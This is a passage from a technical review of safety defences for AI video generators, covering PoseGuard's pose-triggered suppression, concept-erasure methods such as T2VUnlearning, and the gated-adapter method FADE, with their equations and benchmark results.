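The LoRA loss doesn't reward the generator for producing normal videos from harmless poses, so an adapter that darkened every video would satisfy it perfectly. Safe and unsafe skeletons are both stick figures, and the generator receives both with a photograph and noise, so their internal representations probably have much in common. Struppek and colleagues' text encoder failed in a similar way when they trained it with the backdoor term alone.

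Larger adapters did more damage to harmless videos. When Wang and colleagues increased the rank from 4 to 64, suppression improved slightly, but SSIM on those videos fell from about 0.85 to 0.58. They attribute the drop to overfitting and recommend a rank of 4.

These results do not show that LoRA itself is unsuitable, because the two versions of PoseGuard differ both in how many parameters they train and in whether they use harmless examples. An adapter trained with both loss terms would have separated these effects, but Wang and colleagues do not report one. Judging by the evidence from text encoders, the lack of harmless examples probably explains much of the damage.

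The practical advantage of LoRA is also unclear. Wang and colleagues say that full fine-tuning takes considerably more computing resources, but they give no training times and name only one kind of graphics card, with 48 GB of memory. If full fine-tuning fits on such a card, most developers of video generators have the hardware for it. With either version, the generator took about 4.7 seconds per frame, the same as without a defence.

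### Blurred frames as a safe target

Wang and colleagues also trained adapters with a blurred copy of the reference photograph as the safe target. The user then gets an indistinct picture of the person in the photograph, who should not be in the unsafe pose. Harmless videos lost much less quality:

| Unsafe poses in LoRA training | Harmless videos: FVD | Harmless videos: SSIM | Harmless videos: LPIPS | Unsafe poses: SSIM with undefended output |
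|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 231 | 0.884 | 0.097 | 0.790 |
| 8 | 279 | 0.877 | 0.110 | 0.798 |
| 16 | 327 | 0.865 | 0.142 | 0.778 |
| 32 | 292 | 0.869 | 0.130 | 0.765 |

With 32 poses, SSIM on harmless videos was 0.869 for blurred frames and 0.512 for black frames. This is probably because a blurred photograph keeps the colours and background of the reference photograph. It is therefore closer to what the generator already produces, and the adapter has to change less than it does for a black frame. If some of that change affects harmless videos, they lose a little detail instead of turning dark.

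The suppression scores are harder to interpret. An SSIM of almost 0.8 means the defended output still closely resembles the undefended one. This could happen even if PoseGuard works as planned, because both outputs would show the same person in similar clothes against the same background, but it could also happen if the unsafe pose were still faintly visible. Wang and colleagues describe the suppression as strong and report PSR values between 0.958 and 1.000, but they do not define PSR.

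A developer who expects to block many poses would probably prefer blurred frames if the blur reliably hides the pose. Black frames remove more of the original video but, at least with these adapters, preserve other users' harmless videos much less well. Wang and colleagues do not report figures for full fine-tuning with blurred targets, which might preserve harmless videos even better.

### One adapter for each unsafe pose

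A developer may discover new unsafe poses after training. To avoid starting again, Wang and colleagues trained a separate adapter for each of several poses and combined them:

$$\Delta W=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\alpha_i B_i A_i$$

Here $\Delta W$ is the total correction to a frozen weight matrix, $B_iA_i$ is the adapter for pose $i$ and $\alpha_i$ is its weight. Wang and colleagues started with equal weights of $1/N$, so with ten adapters, each has a tenth of its original strength.

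| Adapters combined | Harmless videos: FVD | Harmless videos: SSIM | Unsafe poses: SSIM with undefended output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 571 | 0.840 | 0.088 |
| 2 | 477 | 0.857 | 0.136 |
| 4 | 638 | 0.778 | 0.172 |
| 6 | 662 | 0.820 | 0.300 |
| 8 | 813 | 0.726 | 0.303 |
| 10 | 772 | 0.760 | 0.397 |

Video quality and the suppression of unsafe poses both declined as Wang and colleagues added adapters. The arithmetic of combining adapters may explain both declines. Every adapter learned to produce black frames, so their shared effects add up and still darken harmless videos. But each adapter's response to its own pose has only a fraction of its former influence, and the other adapters may not reinforce it.

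Training one adapter on several poses preserved video quality better than using separate adapters. With eight poses, the jointly trained adapter had an FVD of 631 on harmless videos, compared with 813 for eight separate adapters. The separate adapters changed unsafe output slightly more as measured by SSIM, but slightly less by LPIPS.

Wang and colleagues say that adjusting the individual weights improves the defence further, but they do not report by how much. Raising one adapter's weight would strengthen the response to its pose but also increase that adapter's effect on every other video. The results do not support their claim that the method can keep expanding to new poses, because ten adapters already harmed both quality and suppression, and their collection contains 50 poses.

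### Photographs and facial expressions as triggers

PoseGuard can also use a reference photograph as the trigger. Wang and colleagues used full fine-tuning to train the generator to refuse to animate four protected photographs. The SSIM between defended and undefended output was 0.001, compared with 0.061 with four poses as triggers. Wang and colleagues suggest that photographs work better because they contain so much information about a person's identity.

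Suppression measured by LPIPS was almost the same, however, at 0.538 for photographs and 0.533 for poses. Using photographs also degraded harmless videos more, with an FVD of 522 compared with 282 for poses. People in other photographs probably share many visual features with the protected people, and the generator needs those features to preserve a person's appearance.

Wang and colleagues present this experiment as a defence against impersonation. That defence would require the generator to recognise other photographs of the same person, and they report no figures for such a test. The trouble that Hintersdorf and colleagues had with faces in CLIP suggests that this recognition would be difficult. The developer also needs a photograph of each protected person before releasing the model. Zhou and colleagues' method avoids this requirement by altering the photograph before its owner publishes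 it.

Wang and colleagues also experimented with AniPortrait, which animates a portrait according to facial landmarks, the positions of points such as the corners of the mouth. They trained its denoising network to suppress harmful expressions. They show an unsafe expression that the defence blocks and a safe one that it leaves alone, but they provide no measurements. The experiment suggests that the loss can work with another kind of condition, but it provides little evidence of how reliably.

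### Different output and safe output

The suppression scores measure how much PoseGuard changes a video, not how safe the video becomes. If the defended generator drew the same offensive salute but corrupted the background and changed the person's clothes, SSIM would fall even though the salute remained. A clear video of the person standing harmlessly might get a worse suppression score because it would share more pixels with the original.

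The sample pictures are somewhat reassuring. They show black or badly distorted frames where the undefended generator reproduced the unsafe pose. But Wang and colleagues do not report how often this happened across all photographs and poses, and they used neither human judges nor an unsafe-content classifier.

A pose estimator could have provided a more direct test. Zablotskaia and colleagues ran one on their generated videos and measured the average distance between a person's joints in the generated video and in the real one. A small distance was a sign that the generator had followed the movement. For an unsafe pose, a developer would want the estimator to find a very different pose or nobody at all.

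It is also uncertain whether PoseGuard responds to unsafe poses in general or only to those in its training set. The largest version was trained on 32 of the 50 poses, but Wang and colleagues report no test on the other 18. PoseGuard still responded when they slightly shifted, resized or rotated a skeleton, though this is much easier than recognising a different sexual pose that was not in its training set. They plan to add a new adapter for each new pose, which suggests that they did not expect PoseGuard to generalise far.

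Newer generators will make a list of unsafe poses harder to maintain. *PoseAnything* describes a system that accepts arbitrary skeletons, including those of non-human characters. A skeleton with different limbs or proportions may show the same act as a listed pose without matching its geometry.

### Harmless poses outside a fashion show

Wang and colleagues measured harmless output only on the fashion videos, which are an easy case because the person stands in front of a camera to show a dress. Damage is most likely to appear in harmless poses that resemble unsafe ones. For a generator that blocks kneeling, useful tests would include someone tying a shoelace, praying or weeding a garden.

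More varied data was available. *Animate Anyone* also tested its generator on TikTok dances and TED talks, and Zablotskaia and colleagues used 285 test videos of people practising tai chi. The dance and tai chi videos would have included low stances, raised arms and other movements that a list of unsafe poses might accidentally cover.

*InGuard*, which protects image generators, used a more demanding test: a benchmark of 10,000 prompts, including harmless ones close to the boundary between safe and unsafe content. InGuard disturbed harmless requests 57.5% to 73.5% less than an external filter did, with a safety rate at least as high. Wang and colleagues have no comparable figure for PoseGuard. Their closest evidence is a set of pictures showing normal output after they altered a pose enough to remove its unsafe meaning.

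### Choosing which poses to block

Wang and colleagues define a pose as unsafe if the finished video might cause harm, but the generator receives only a photograph and the position of the limbs. The same kneeling skeleton could produce a video of a marriage proposal, a prayer or a politician begging a rival for mercy. PoseGuard pairs the skeleton with a safe target in all three cases.

A developer could try to make the rule more precise by training on combinations of photographs and poses. For example, the generator could produce blank or blurred frames when given one politician's photograph and a kneeling pose, but still animate everyone else. This would require many more training examples, and it would still not account for the video's purpose, because a satirist and a propagandist may submit identical inputs.

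Another problem is that the list relies partly on Civitai's tags, which describe whole pictures. A picture may have an adult tag because the person in it is naked, but a skeleton contains no clothes or skin, so the pose that remains may be ordinary. Wang and colleagues say they also used filtering and expert judgement, but they do not explain how they decided doubtful cases.

Blocking copyright-sensitive poses is harder to justify than blocking most sexual ones. Wang and colleagues cite no law or court decision on whether anyone has exclusive rights to a pose. A celebrity might license a pose to an advertiser or want to use it in their own video. A hosted service can make an exception for someone with permission, but PoseGuard treats every user of the published weights alike.

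Users would also struggle to examine these choices. Wang and colleagues offer their full collection to researchers on request, subject to ethical review, but someone who downloads a protected generator receives only its weights and cannot look up whether a pose that produced a black frame was on the list. The same training would work for a gesture used by a protest movement, and Wang and colleagues' additional examples include "any other poses" that a defender may wish to block.

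## Erasing a concept from a text-to-video model by fine-tuning

PoseGuard trains a generator to respond differently to certain inputs, but the generator can still produce what those inputs describe. Concept erasure is meant to remove that ability, so that the model cannot generate a particular person, a painter's style or a naked body, however a user words the prompt. A developer could instead delete the unwanted material from the training data and retrain the model, but this costs too much for most video generators. Researchers therefore fine-tune the finished model, mostly with methods adapted from image generators.

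### A text encoder borrowed from an image model

An early attempt, which first appeared in 2024, avoided training on video. Liu and Tan (2025), in *Unlearning Concepts from Text-to-Video Diffusion Models*, used the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, which has the same text encoder as the video generator LaVie. They erased a concept from the encoder in the image generator and then moved the encoder into LaVie, leaving both denoising networks unchanged.

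Liu and Tan first used Stable Diffusion to generate four pictures of the concept, for example the cartoon dog Snoopy. They then computed the usual noise-prediction loss for these pictures with the prompt "Snoopy", but adjusted the encoder to increase the loss instead of reducing it, which is known as gradient ascent. They stopped after five passes over the pictures to limit the effect on other concepts. This took about 100 seconds on a consumer graphics card.

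The evidence consists of sample videos, and Liu and Tan do not report how often the erasure worked. After erasure, a prompt for Snoopy walking in a park produced the shadow of a wolf, and one for Elon Musk in a space suit no longer produced his face. Erasing a concept could also affect similar ones. After the Eiffel Tower was erased, a prompt for a cat climbing Tokyo Tower produced what seemed to be an ordinary building.

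The method also requires an image generator with exactly the same text encoder. As with Buster, a user can undo the protection by putting the original encoder back.

### Training away from a concept

Negative guidance changes the denoising network instead. It comes from ESD, a 2023 method for image generators, and Ye, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *T2VUnlearning*, adapted it to video. The starting point is a formula for how likely the new model should be to generate a given video:

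$$p_{\theta'}(x_t)\propto\frac{p_\theta(x_t)}{p_\theta(c\mid x_t)^{\eta}}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the original parameters and $\theta'$ for the new ones, $x_t$ is a noisy latent, and $p_\theta(c\mid x_t)$ is the probability that it shows the concept $c$. The strength of the erasure is set by $\eta$. Suppose $\eta=1$ and the original model is equally likely to generate either of two videos, but the first has a 90% probability of showing the concept and the second has a 1% probability. The new model should generate the second video 90 times as often as the first.

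A denoising network does not output these probabilities, but its predictions contain the information needed to apply the formula. Up to a known scale, they give the direction in which a latent becomes more probable. By Bayes' theorem, the direction in which the concept becomes more probable is therefore the difference between the prediction with the concept as a prompt and the prediction without a prompt. This gives a new training target:

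$$v_{\text{neg}}=v_\theta(x_t,t)-\eta\left[v_\theta(x_t,c,t)-v_\theta(x_t,t)\right]$$

Here $v_\theta$ is the original network's velocity prediction. Classifier-free guidance adds a multiple of the difference in brackets, while negative guidance subtracts it. The new network learns to produce this target when it receives the concept as a prompt:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{unlearn}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert v_{\text{neg}}-v_{\theta'}(x_t,c,t)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

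As an example, take a latent with only two values. Without a prompt, the original network predicts $(0.2,\,0.5)$, and with the prompt "nudity" it predicts $(0.6,\,0.4)$. The concept therefore shifts the prediction by $(0.4,\,-0.1)$. With $\eta=3$, the target is

$$(0.2,\,0.5)-3\,(0.4,\,-0.1)=(-1.0,\,0.8)$$

The new network starts as a copy of the original, so it first predicts $(0.6,\,0.4)$, with a squared error of $1.6^2+0.4^2=2.72$. Training reduces this error until the word "nudity" shifts the prediction three times as far as before, in the opposite direction.

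Classifier-free guidance then amplifies the new shift as it did the old one. If the guidance scale is 5 and the prediction without a prompt has not changed, the program would use $(0.2,\,0.5)+5\,(-1.2,\,0.3)=(-5.8,\,2.0)$.

The developer needs no pornographic videos for this training because the original model makes the training examples by starting from random noise and removing part of it. The original model also makes both predictions used in the target.

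### Enriched prompts, a mask and a related concept

Ye and colleagues freeze the original weights and train a small adapter after each attention layer. *EraseAnything++* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) later took a similar approach with LoRA adapters for both image and video generators. T2VUnlearning adds three things to the basic loss.

The first is a set of more detailed prompts. When Ye and colleagues erased "beagle dog" using only that phrase, the model could still generate a beagle if the prompt described it running on a grassy lawn. This gap is serious because recent video generators usually receive long prompts that a language model has written from a user's short request. Ye and colleagues therefore had an uncensored version of the language model Llama 3 write prompts that placed the concept in detailed scenes, and used these to generate the training examples.

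Detailed scenes create a new problem, since a model that learns to avoid beagles on lawns may also forget lawns. A mask limits this damage. The attention layers calculate how strongly each part of the video responds to each word. Ye and colleagues average these scores over the words for the concept and apply a threshold, which gives a mask $M$ that is 1 where the concept appears and 0 elsewhere. A second loss discourages the adapters from changing anything outside that region:

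$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{loc}}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\lVert o^l\odot(1-M)\rVert_2^2$$

Here $o^l$ is the output of the adapter at layer $l$, $L$ is the number of layers, and $\odot$ multiplies the two arrays element by element.

The third addition preserves a related concept, such as "person" when the target is nudity. For this concept, the new network has to match the original network's predictions. The complete loss is

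$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{unlearn}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{loc}}+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pre}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pre}}$ is the squared difference between the two networks' predictions for the related concept. Ye and colleagues used $\alpha=\beta=5$ for HunyuanVideo. For CogVideoX they used $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$, so those models had no protection for a related concept.

They removed each part in turn while erasing nudity from HunyuanVideo. The object score comes from VBench, a benchmark for video models, and measures how reliably the model generates harmless objects on request.

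| Version | Frames flagged for nudity | Object score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified HunyuanVideo | 78.1% | 88.6 |
| Full T2VUnlearning | 12.7% | 87.0 |
| Without enriched prompts | 50.7% | 86.2 |
| Without the mask | 0.5% | 81.8 |
| Without the related concept | 8.4% | 68.4 |

Without enriched prompts, most of the nudity remained. The other two parts weakened the erasure but protected harmless content, and the related concept provided most of that protection. Surprisingly, preserving the single concept "person" helped the model draw unrelated objects, possibly because any examples of normal output keep the adapters from changing every video in the same way, as they did in the LoRA version of PoseGuard.

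The strength $\eta$ involves a similar trade-off. With $\eta=1$, NudeNet, the nudity detector, still flagged 37.9% of HunyuanVideo's frames. With $\eta=7$, it flagged only 1.2%, but the object score fell to 73.5. Ye and colleagues chose $\eta=3$ for this task and $\eta=7$ for all their experiments on CogVideoX.

Training required little compute by the standards of video generation. Erasing one concept took about two hours on a single V100 GPU for CogVideoX-2B and HunyuanVideo, and about four hours for CogVideoX-5B.

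### Results on detailed nudity prompts

Ye and colleagues compared T2VUnlearning with two methods that do not change the model's weights: negative prompting, which steers each denoising step away from a description of the unwanted content, and SAFREE, which removes the harmful part of the encoded prompt. They tested the CogVideoX models on 100 detailed prompts and HunyuanVideo on 50, generating 49 frames per video.

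| Frames flagged for nudity | CogVideoX-2B | CogVideoX-5B | HunyuanVideo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 57.1% | 61.8% | 78.1% |
| Negative prompt | 36.0% | 46.4% | 55.4% |
| SAFREE | 32.4% | 35.1% | 48.4% |
| T2VUnlearning | 19.7% | 16.5% | 12.7% |

T2VUnlearning removed 65% to 84% of the flagged frames, considerably more than either alternative. But many remained, including almost one frame in five on CogVideoX-2B.

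The test also favoured T2VUnlearning somewhat, because Ye and colleagues used a language model to enrich the test prompts, as they had with the training prompts. Prompts written by people are a better check. On sexually explicit prompts from the SafeSora dataset, T2VUnlearning reduced detections of the most explicit content in HunyuanVideo's output by more than 80%.

On HunyuanVideo, T2VUnlearning lowered the score for generating harmless objects by less than two points. SAFREE reduced it to 48.5, and its videos sometimes showed people instead of the requested objects. Negative prompts raised the score to 91.9, although some videos had oversaturated colours.

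### Objects and celebrities

The side effects were larger when Ye and colleagues erased objects from CogVideoX-2B. They chose ten classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and erased one at a time. After each erasure, they used an image classifier to check for the erased object and the other nine.

| Method | Frames where the classifier missed the erased object | Frames where it recognised the other objects |
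|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 21.6% | 78.4% |
| Negative prompt | 48.6% | 65.4% |
| SAFREE | 61.7% | 53.5% |
| T2VUnlearning | 92.4% | 54.0% |

A successful erasure raises the first figure without lowering the second. T2VUnlearning erased the most, but recognition of the other objects fell by 24 percentage points from the unmodified model. Erasing "garbage truck" lowered it to 42.0%. Ye and colleagues call T2VUnlearning's preservation of other objects comparable to that of the other methods, which is fair for SAFREE but not for negative prompts. Part of the fall in recognition may be because Ye and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0 for this model, which removed the preservation term.

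Counting only the classifier's top answer also makes the erasure look more complete than it was. After Ye and colleagues erased churches, "church" was the top answer in only 18% of frames, but it was among the top five in 60%. Many of these videos probably still showed something like a church.

Faces are harder to separate because they resemble each other more than objects do. Ye and colleagues erased five public figures, again one at a time, and measured how similar the generated faces were to real ones using features from a face-recognition network.

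| Generator | Original likeness | Erased person | The other four people |
|---|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX-2B | 0.258 | 0.091 | 0.189 |
| CogVideoX-5B | 0.385 | 0.116 | 0.254 |
| HunyuanVideo | 0.414 | 0.174 | 0.380 |

On CogVideoX-5B, the four people Ye and colleagues meant to preserve lost about a third of their likeness. HunyuanVideo preserved them much better, which Ye and colleagues attribute to the model's robustness. But it was also the only model they trained with the preservation term, and that term covered one of the four people tested.

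HunyuanVideo's average also obscures one weak result. Joe Biden's likeness score fell only from 0.399 to 0.299, so the model may still have produced a recognisable face.

### Later tests by other researchers

Researchers who developed competing methods have since tested T2VUnlearning. Their results give some idea of how well it works outside the original experiments, though the researchers may have tuned their own methods more carefully.

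Rudnik, Polowczyk and colleagues (2026), in *FOMO*, tested how well T2VUnlearning erases nudity from HunyuanVideo. They used a vision-language model to classify whole videos generated from four sets of prompts. It classified 53.1% of the videos as unsafe before erasure and 23.0% after.

In *CleanVideo*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar range with SafeSora prompts. T2VUnlearning reduced the share of videos with nudity from 20.4% to 3.6% on CogVideoX-5B, but only from 26.8% to 17.8% on HunyuanVideo. The method works on the models Ye and colleagues designed it for, but less consistently than expected from their own figures.

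T2VUnlearning performed much worse on Wan2.1. In *FADE*, a paper on adapters that respond to individual frames, Li, Deng and colleagues (2026) used it to try to erase ten classes of object from the 1.3-billion-parameter version of the model. They excluded one class, a fish called the tench, from the results because Wan2.1 draws it as a duck. Across the other nine, T2VUnlearning reduced average object presence only from 77.8% to 65.7%. For golf balls, it fell from 99.1% to 89.7%. FVD on unrelated prompts rose from 147 to 216, so the model's harmless videos got worse even though most of the objects remained.

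The number of targets probably explains part of the gap. Ye and colleagues erased one object at a time, while Li, Deng and colleagues erased all their target objects from a single model. Liao and colleagues tested both approaches on CogVideoX-2B. With T2VUnlearning, object presence was 4.4% when they erased one object and 32.1% when they erased five together.

Fine-tuning can still remove many concepts at once. Li, Deng and colleagues also trained one adapter of their own on 16 concepts together, after a separate edit to the weights. It reduced object presence to 1.8% but badly damaged the generator, raising FVD to 729. With many targets, a developer may have to choose between leaving some of the content in place and ruining other videos.

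The design of Wan2.1 may also matter. CogVideoX and HunyuanVideo process text and video together in the same attention layers, and T2VUnlearning uses those layers for both its mask and its adapters. In Wan2.1, text enters through separate cross-attention layers, so anyone adapting the method must decide again where to put the adapters. *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur* (2026) reports that erasure depends on matching the concept to the right layers. But objects are not unusually hard to erase from Wan2.1. When Li, Deng and colleagues tested five object classes on several generators, their own method left object presence at 5.1% on Wan2.1 and 6.3% on CogVideoX-2B.

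A third possibility is that the training settings did not suit the new model. Ye and colleagues used values of $\eta$ from 3 to 7 depending on the generator and the concept, and their results depended heavily on the value chosen. Li, Deng and colleagues gave every method the same prompts, random seeds, sampling procedure and judges, but this does not ensure that the training settings suited each method. A low $\eta$ alone would probably not explain the result, because weak training should have done less damage to unrelated videos.

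Tests of ESD, which lacks T2VUnlearning's additions, suggest that the problem is not limited to one method. Li, Deng and colleagues applied two versions of ESD to Wan2.1, and object presence afterwards was 63.5% and 66.4%. When Rudnik and colleagues adapted ESD to HunyuanVideo and erased only nudity, the share of unsafe videos fell from 53.1% to 1.8%. Negative guidance can therefore remove a single concept almost completely from one generator but leave most of the targets in another. The experiments differ in generator, content and number of targets, so it is unclear which difference mattered most. Erasing one object at a time from Wan2.1 with T2VUnlearning would help separate these explanations.

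### Erasure without a fixed replacement

With PoseGuard, the developer decides in advance what an unsafe input should produce, whereas negative guidance only specifies what the prediction should move away from. In the earlier example, the target $(-1.0,\,0.8)$ came from extending a line between two predictions, not from a real video or safe prompt. With a large $\eta$, the target may be something the original network would never produce.

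The developer therefore cannot know what will replace the erased concept. The model might produce an ordinary video with a different subject, or a distorted one. This also makes testing harder. A program can easily check whether a frame is black, but to test an erased model, the developer needs a detector that recognises every form of the unwanted content.

Erasing a concept may also change the rest of the scene. Rudnik and colleagues used an image network's features to measure how similar videos were before and after nudity erasure, with 1 meaning no change. ESD had a low rate of unsafe videos but scored only 0.20, so its scenes changed a lot. T2VUnlearning scored 0.39.

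But a successful erasure can preserve more of a mixed request than a black frame does. If someone asks for a landscape in the style of a protected painter, the model can still draw the landscape. The training also starts from the concept instead of a list of forbidden inputs, which might help it cover requests the developer did not anticipate. This advantage is limited, since in the experiment without enriched prompts the model still produced a lot of nudity when the test prompts were more detailed than the training ones.

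Two of the newer methods combine erasure with a chosen replacement. Liao and colleagues pair each unsafe prompt with a safe one that changes as little as possible. For example, they pair a prompt for a naked woman swimming in a pool at sunset with one for a woman in a swimsuit in the same scene. Their training target is the original model's prediction for the safe prompt:

$$v_{\text{safe}}=v_\theta(x_t,p^s,t)$$

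Here $p^s$ is the safe prompt. The target is now a prediction the original network makes, and unlike a black frame, it changes with the request. Rudnik and colleagues also train towards a safe prompt, but only in the part of the video that contains the concept. Their method scored 0.65 for similarity to the original scene and left 19.5% of videos unsafe.

This approach works best when the unsafe content has an obvious substitute, and Liao and colleagues limit their method to concepts that have one they can define reliably. Clothes can replace nudity, but it is less clear what should replace racism, which may depend on the whole situation. In Rudnik and colleagues' tests, the share of unsafe videos fell from 59.0% to 7.8% for violence, but only from 57.8% to 28.9% for racism.

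## Switching suppression on by prompt, frame and denoising step

Erasing content from a video raises two problems that still images don't. An object erased from most of a clip can reappear in a few frames, and some unsafe content is a movement, such as a kick, rather than an object. In October 2026, Li, Deng and colleagues addressed the first problem with FADE, which varies the strength of suppression with the prompt, the frame and the denoising step. A month earlier, two papers had addressed the second, *Motion Concept Unlearning in Video Diffusion Models* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) and one by Rudnik and colleagues. Both tried to remove a movement while keeping the person and the scene.

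### Erased objects that reappear

Li, Deng and colleagues show a clip from which an earlier method was supposed to erase an English springer, a breed of spaniel, but the dog returns partway through. The usual erasure score can hide such a lapse because it averages the concept's presence over all frames. They therefore also measure the reactivation gap:

$$\text{gap}(V)=\max_f s_V(f)-\frac{1}{F}\sum_{f=1}^{F}s_V(f)$$

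Here $s_V(f)$ is a classifier's confidence, from 0 to 1, that frame $f$ of video $V$ shows the concept, and $F$ is the number of frames. Suppose a clip has 16 frames, and the classifier's confidence is 0.90 in one and 0.02 in each of the other fifteen. The mean is $(0.90+15\times0.02)/16=0.075$, which suggests the concept is almost completely erased. The gap between the highest confidence and the mean is $0.90-0.075=0.825$. A viewer would see the concept briefly and could pause the video there.

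A small gap is not very informative unless the mean is also small, because the gap would be zero even if the object appeared with a confidence of 0.90 in every frame.

Xie, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *PROBE*, describe a similar failure that builds up over a clip. When they tried to bring erased concepts back with an optimised prompt token, some concepts stayed hidden in the early frames and then gradually returned. They plotted the detector's average score at each frame position across many videos. This average shows a steady return towards the end, but it can miss brief reappearances that come at a different point in each clip, which the gap would catch.

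### Redirecting the words

FADE first edits the weights that connect the prompt to the video. In Wan2.1, each cross-attention layer multiplies the prompt's vectors by two matrices. The key matrix affects which parts of the video respond to a word, and the value matrix affects what the word contributes to those parts. Text influences the video only through these layers, so a developer can redirect a concept here without changing the layers that handle motion.

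For each of these matrices, $W$, Li, Deng and colleagues look for a new matrix $W'$ that treats the erased concept like a chosen substitute:

$$\min_{W'}\;s_e\sum_i\lVert W'c_i-Wc_i^{*}\rVert^2+s_p\sum_j\lVert W'p_j-Wp_j\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert W'-W\rVert_F^2$$

The vectors $c_i$ and $c_i^{*}$ represent a concept and its substitute, and each $p_j$ represents a phrase whose effect should stay the same. The last term keeps the new matrix close to the old one. All the terms are squared distances, so linear algebra gives the best $W'$ directly, without training. Solving for all the concepts together takes about a minute.

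The weights are $s_e=1$, $s_p=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.5$. As a simplified example, take a single concept whose vector has length 1, with no phrases to preserve. The solution then gives

$$W'c=\frac{1\times Wc^{*}+0.5\times Wc}{1.5}=\tfrac{2}{3}Wc^{*}+\tfrac{1}{3}Wc$$

A third of the original response remains, while any vector at right angles to $c$ produces the same result as before.

Li, Deng and colleagues adapt the edit to video in two ways. They average the vector for a concept's name with the vectors for four phrases that describe it moving, such as "parachute drifting". They also apply the edit at full strength while the scene takes shape, then reduce it to a fifth of that strength by the last denoising step, because a constant edit made textures too sharp. The program mixes the old and new matrices at every step, so anyone who receives FADE in this form also receives the original matrices.

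The edit alone left the concepts largely visible in sample videos.

### An adapter and a gate for each concept

A separate adapter for each concept removes most of what remains. It adds a correction to the first layer of the feed-forward network in each of Wan2.1's 30 transformer blocks:

$$\Delta W_c(f,t)\,x=B_0D_0x+B_1\left(\phi_c(f,t)\odot D_1x\right)$$

Here $x$ is the input to the layer. The first part is an ordinary LoRA adapter of rank 4, which works the same way in every frame. The second part has rank 2, and the gate $\phi_c$ multiplies each of its two components by a number between 0 and 1.

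The gate is a 290-parameter network whose only inputs are the frame's position in the clip, $f$, and the denoising step, $t$. It therefore cannot detect that a parachute has reappeared in a particular frame. It can at most learn that parachutes tend to need more suppression at certain positions or steps.

The gate in CleanVideo, by Liao and colleagues, uses more information. It multiplies three scores between 0 and 1, based on the prompt, the denoising step and the model's internal features for each part of the video. One low score keeps the gate nearly closed. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 open it to only about 0.08.

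FADE's adapters learn through negative guidance, like those of T2VUnlearning, but with an extra loss for the worst frames:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{worst}}=\frac{1}{3}\sum_{f\in\text{worst three}}\delta_f$$

Here $\delta_f$ is the average squared error in latent frame $f$, which usually covers four frames of the finished video. The training clips have five latent frames. In trial runs, averaging $\delta_f$ over all five let several good frames offset one bad one. Using only the worst frame made training unstable, because which frame was worst could change from one training step to the next.

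Two further losses limit side effects. One penalises abrupt changes in the gate between frames, which would cause flicker. The other penalises any change an adapter makes to the model's predictions on neutral prompts or on prompts for the other erased concepts. For example, the parachute adapter learns not to change predictions on prompts for churches.

### The router as a trigger

Before generation starts, a router decides which adapters to use. It compares every token of the prompt with every token of the concept's name and takes the highest cosine similarity, $s$. The strength of the adapter is then

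$$g_c=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s-\tau_c)/T_c}}$$

At a similarity of $\tau_c$, the adapter runs at half strength, and a smaller $T_c$ makes the switch sharper. For "church", Li, Deng and colleagues obtained $\tau_c=0.336$ and $T_c=0.020$. A similarity of 0.40 then gives a strength of 0.96. A similarity of 0.27 gives 0.04, which is below the program's cutoff of 0.05, so the church adapter stays off.

FADE's router works like the trigger in an inverted backdoor, since a feature of the input switches on a trained response. For most harmless prompts, the router activates no adapter and only the edit to the key and value matrices remains, whereas PoseGuard's adapters affect every video. Unlike the trigger in a backdoored network, which is learned during training, the router is a fixed rule in the program that runs the model. A developer can easily inspect and adjust this rule, but a user who has the files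 can run the model without it.

Li, Deng and colleagues first compared a single summary of the prompt with a summary of the concept. This often failed when the concept was only part of a scene, because words about the setting obscured it. Using the best-matching pair of tokens solves that problem but causes false alarms. "An English garden" can activate the adapter for English springers, and the word "van" can activate the one for Van Gogh. They considered shortening "English springer" to "spaniel", but the adapter would then have affected breeds the developer had not meant to erase.

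### Sixteen concepts in one model

The main experiment erased ten objects, five painters' styles and nudity from a single copy of Wan2.1-1.3B. The model used 15 of its 16 adapters. The calibration procedure turned off the adapter for the tench, the fish that Wan2.1 draws as a duck, because the router could not distinguish tench prompts from others.

The strongest of the eight competing methods was *VideoEraser* (2025), which steers each denoising step away from a concept without changing the weights.

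| Measure | Unmodified | VideoEraser | FADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average presence of nine erased objects | 77.8% | 15.5% | 4.9% |
| Similarity to the five painters' works | 90.6% | 74.6% | 35.4% |
| Frames flagged for nudity | 84% | 42% | 19% |
| FVD on neutral prompts (lower is better) | 147 | 203 | 159 |

The object results are the most convincing. A vision-language model and human raters, who did not know which method had produced each clip, gave almost the same figures as the image classifier. When a prompt named two erased objects, an average of 4.0% of their presence remained. However, each object had only five test prompts, with five videos per prompt.

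Nudity was harder to remove, and the detector still flagged almost one frame in five. The starting figure of 84% is surprisingly high for test prompts from I2P, which covers violence and hate as well as sexual content. A sensitive detector setting may partly explain this.

Li, Deng and colleagues also erased 30 celebrities from another copy of the model. A face detector's recognition rate fell from 88.6% to 6.4% for these people, but only from 90.8% to 86.1% for ten others. This separated the erased people from the others much more cleanly than Ye and colleagues' T2VUnlearning did on CogVideoX, though the two studies used different people and measures of likeness.

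FADE worked on larger and newer models too, though it raised FVD somewhat more. On the 14-billion-parameter version of Wan2.1, it left object presence at 7.2% across five objects and raised FVD by 13.6%. On HunyuanVideo-1.5, the figures were 9.2% and 17.2%.

Each adapter takes about four hours to train on one graphics card, so 16 concepts take roughly 64 hours, which a developer can split among several cards. Generation runs at its normal speed when no adapter is active and takes 4.5% longer when two are active.

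Li, Deng and colleagues describe FADE as the first framework, to their knowledge, that erases several concepts from one video model. The claim is doubtful, because Liao and colleagues had reported multi-concept erasure a month earlier.

### Removing parts of FADE

Ablation experiments, which remove one part of a method at a time, show what the gate, the router and the edit contribute:

| Version | Mean object presence | Reactivation gap (percentage points) | FVD |
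|---|---|---|---|
| Full FADE | 4.9% | 2.7 | 159 |
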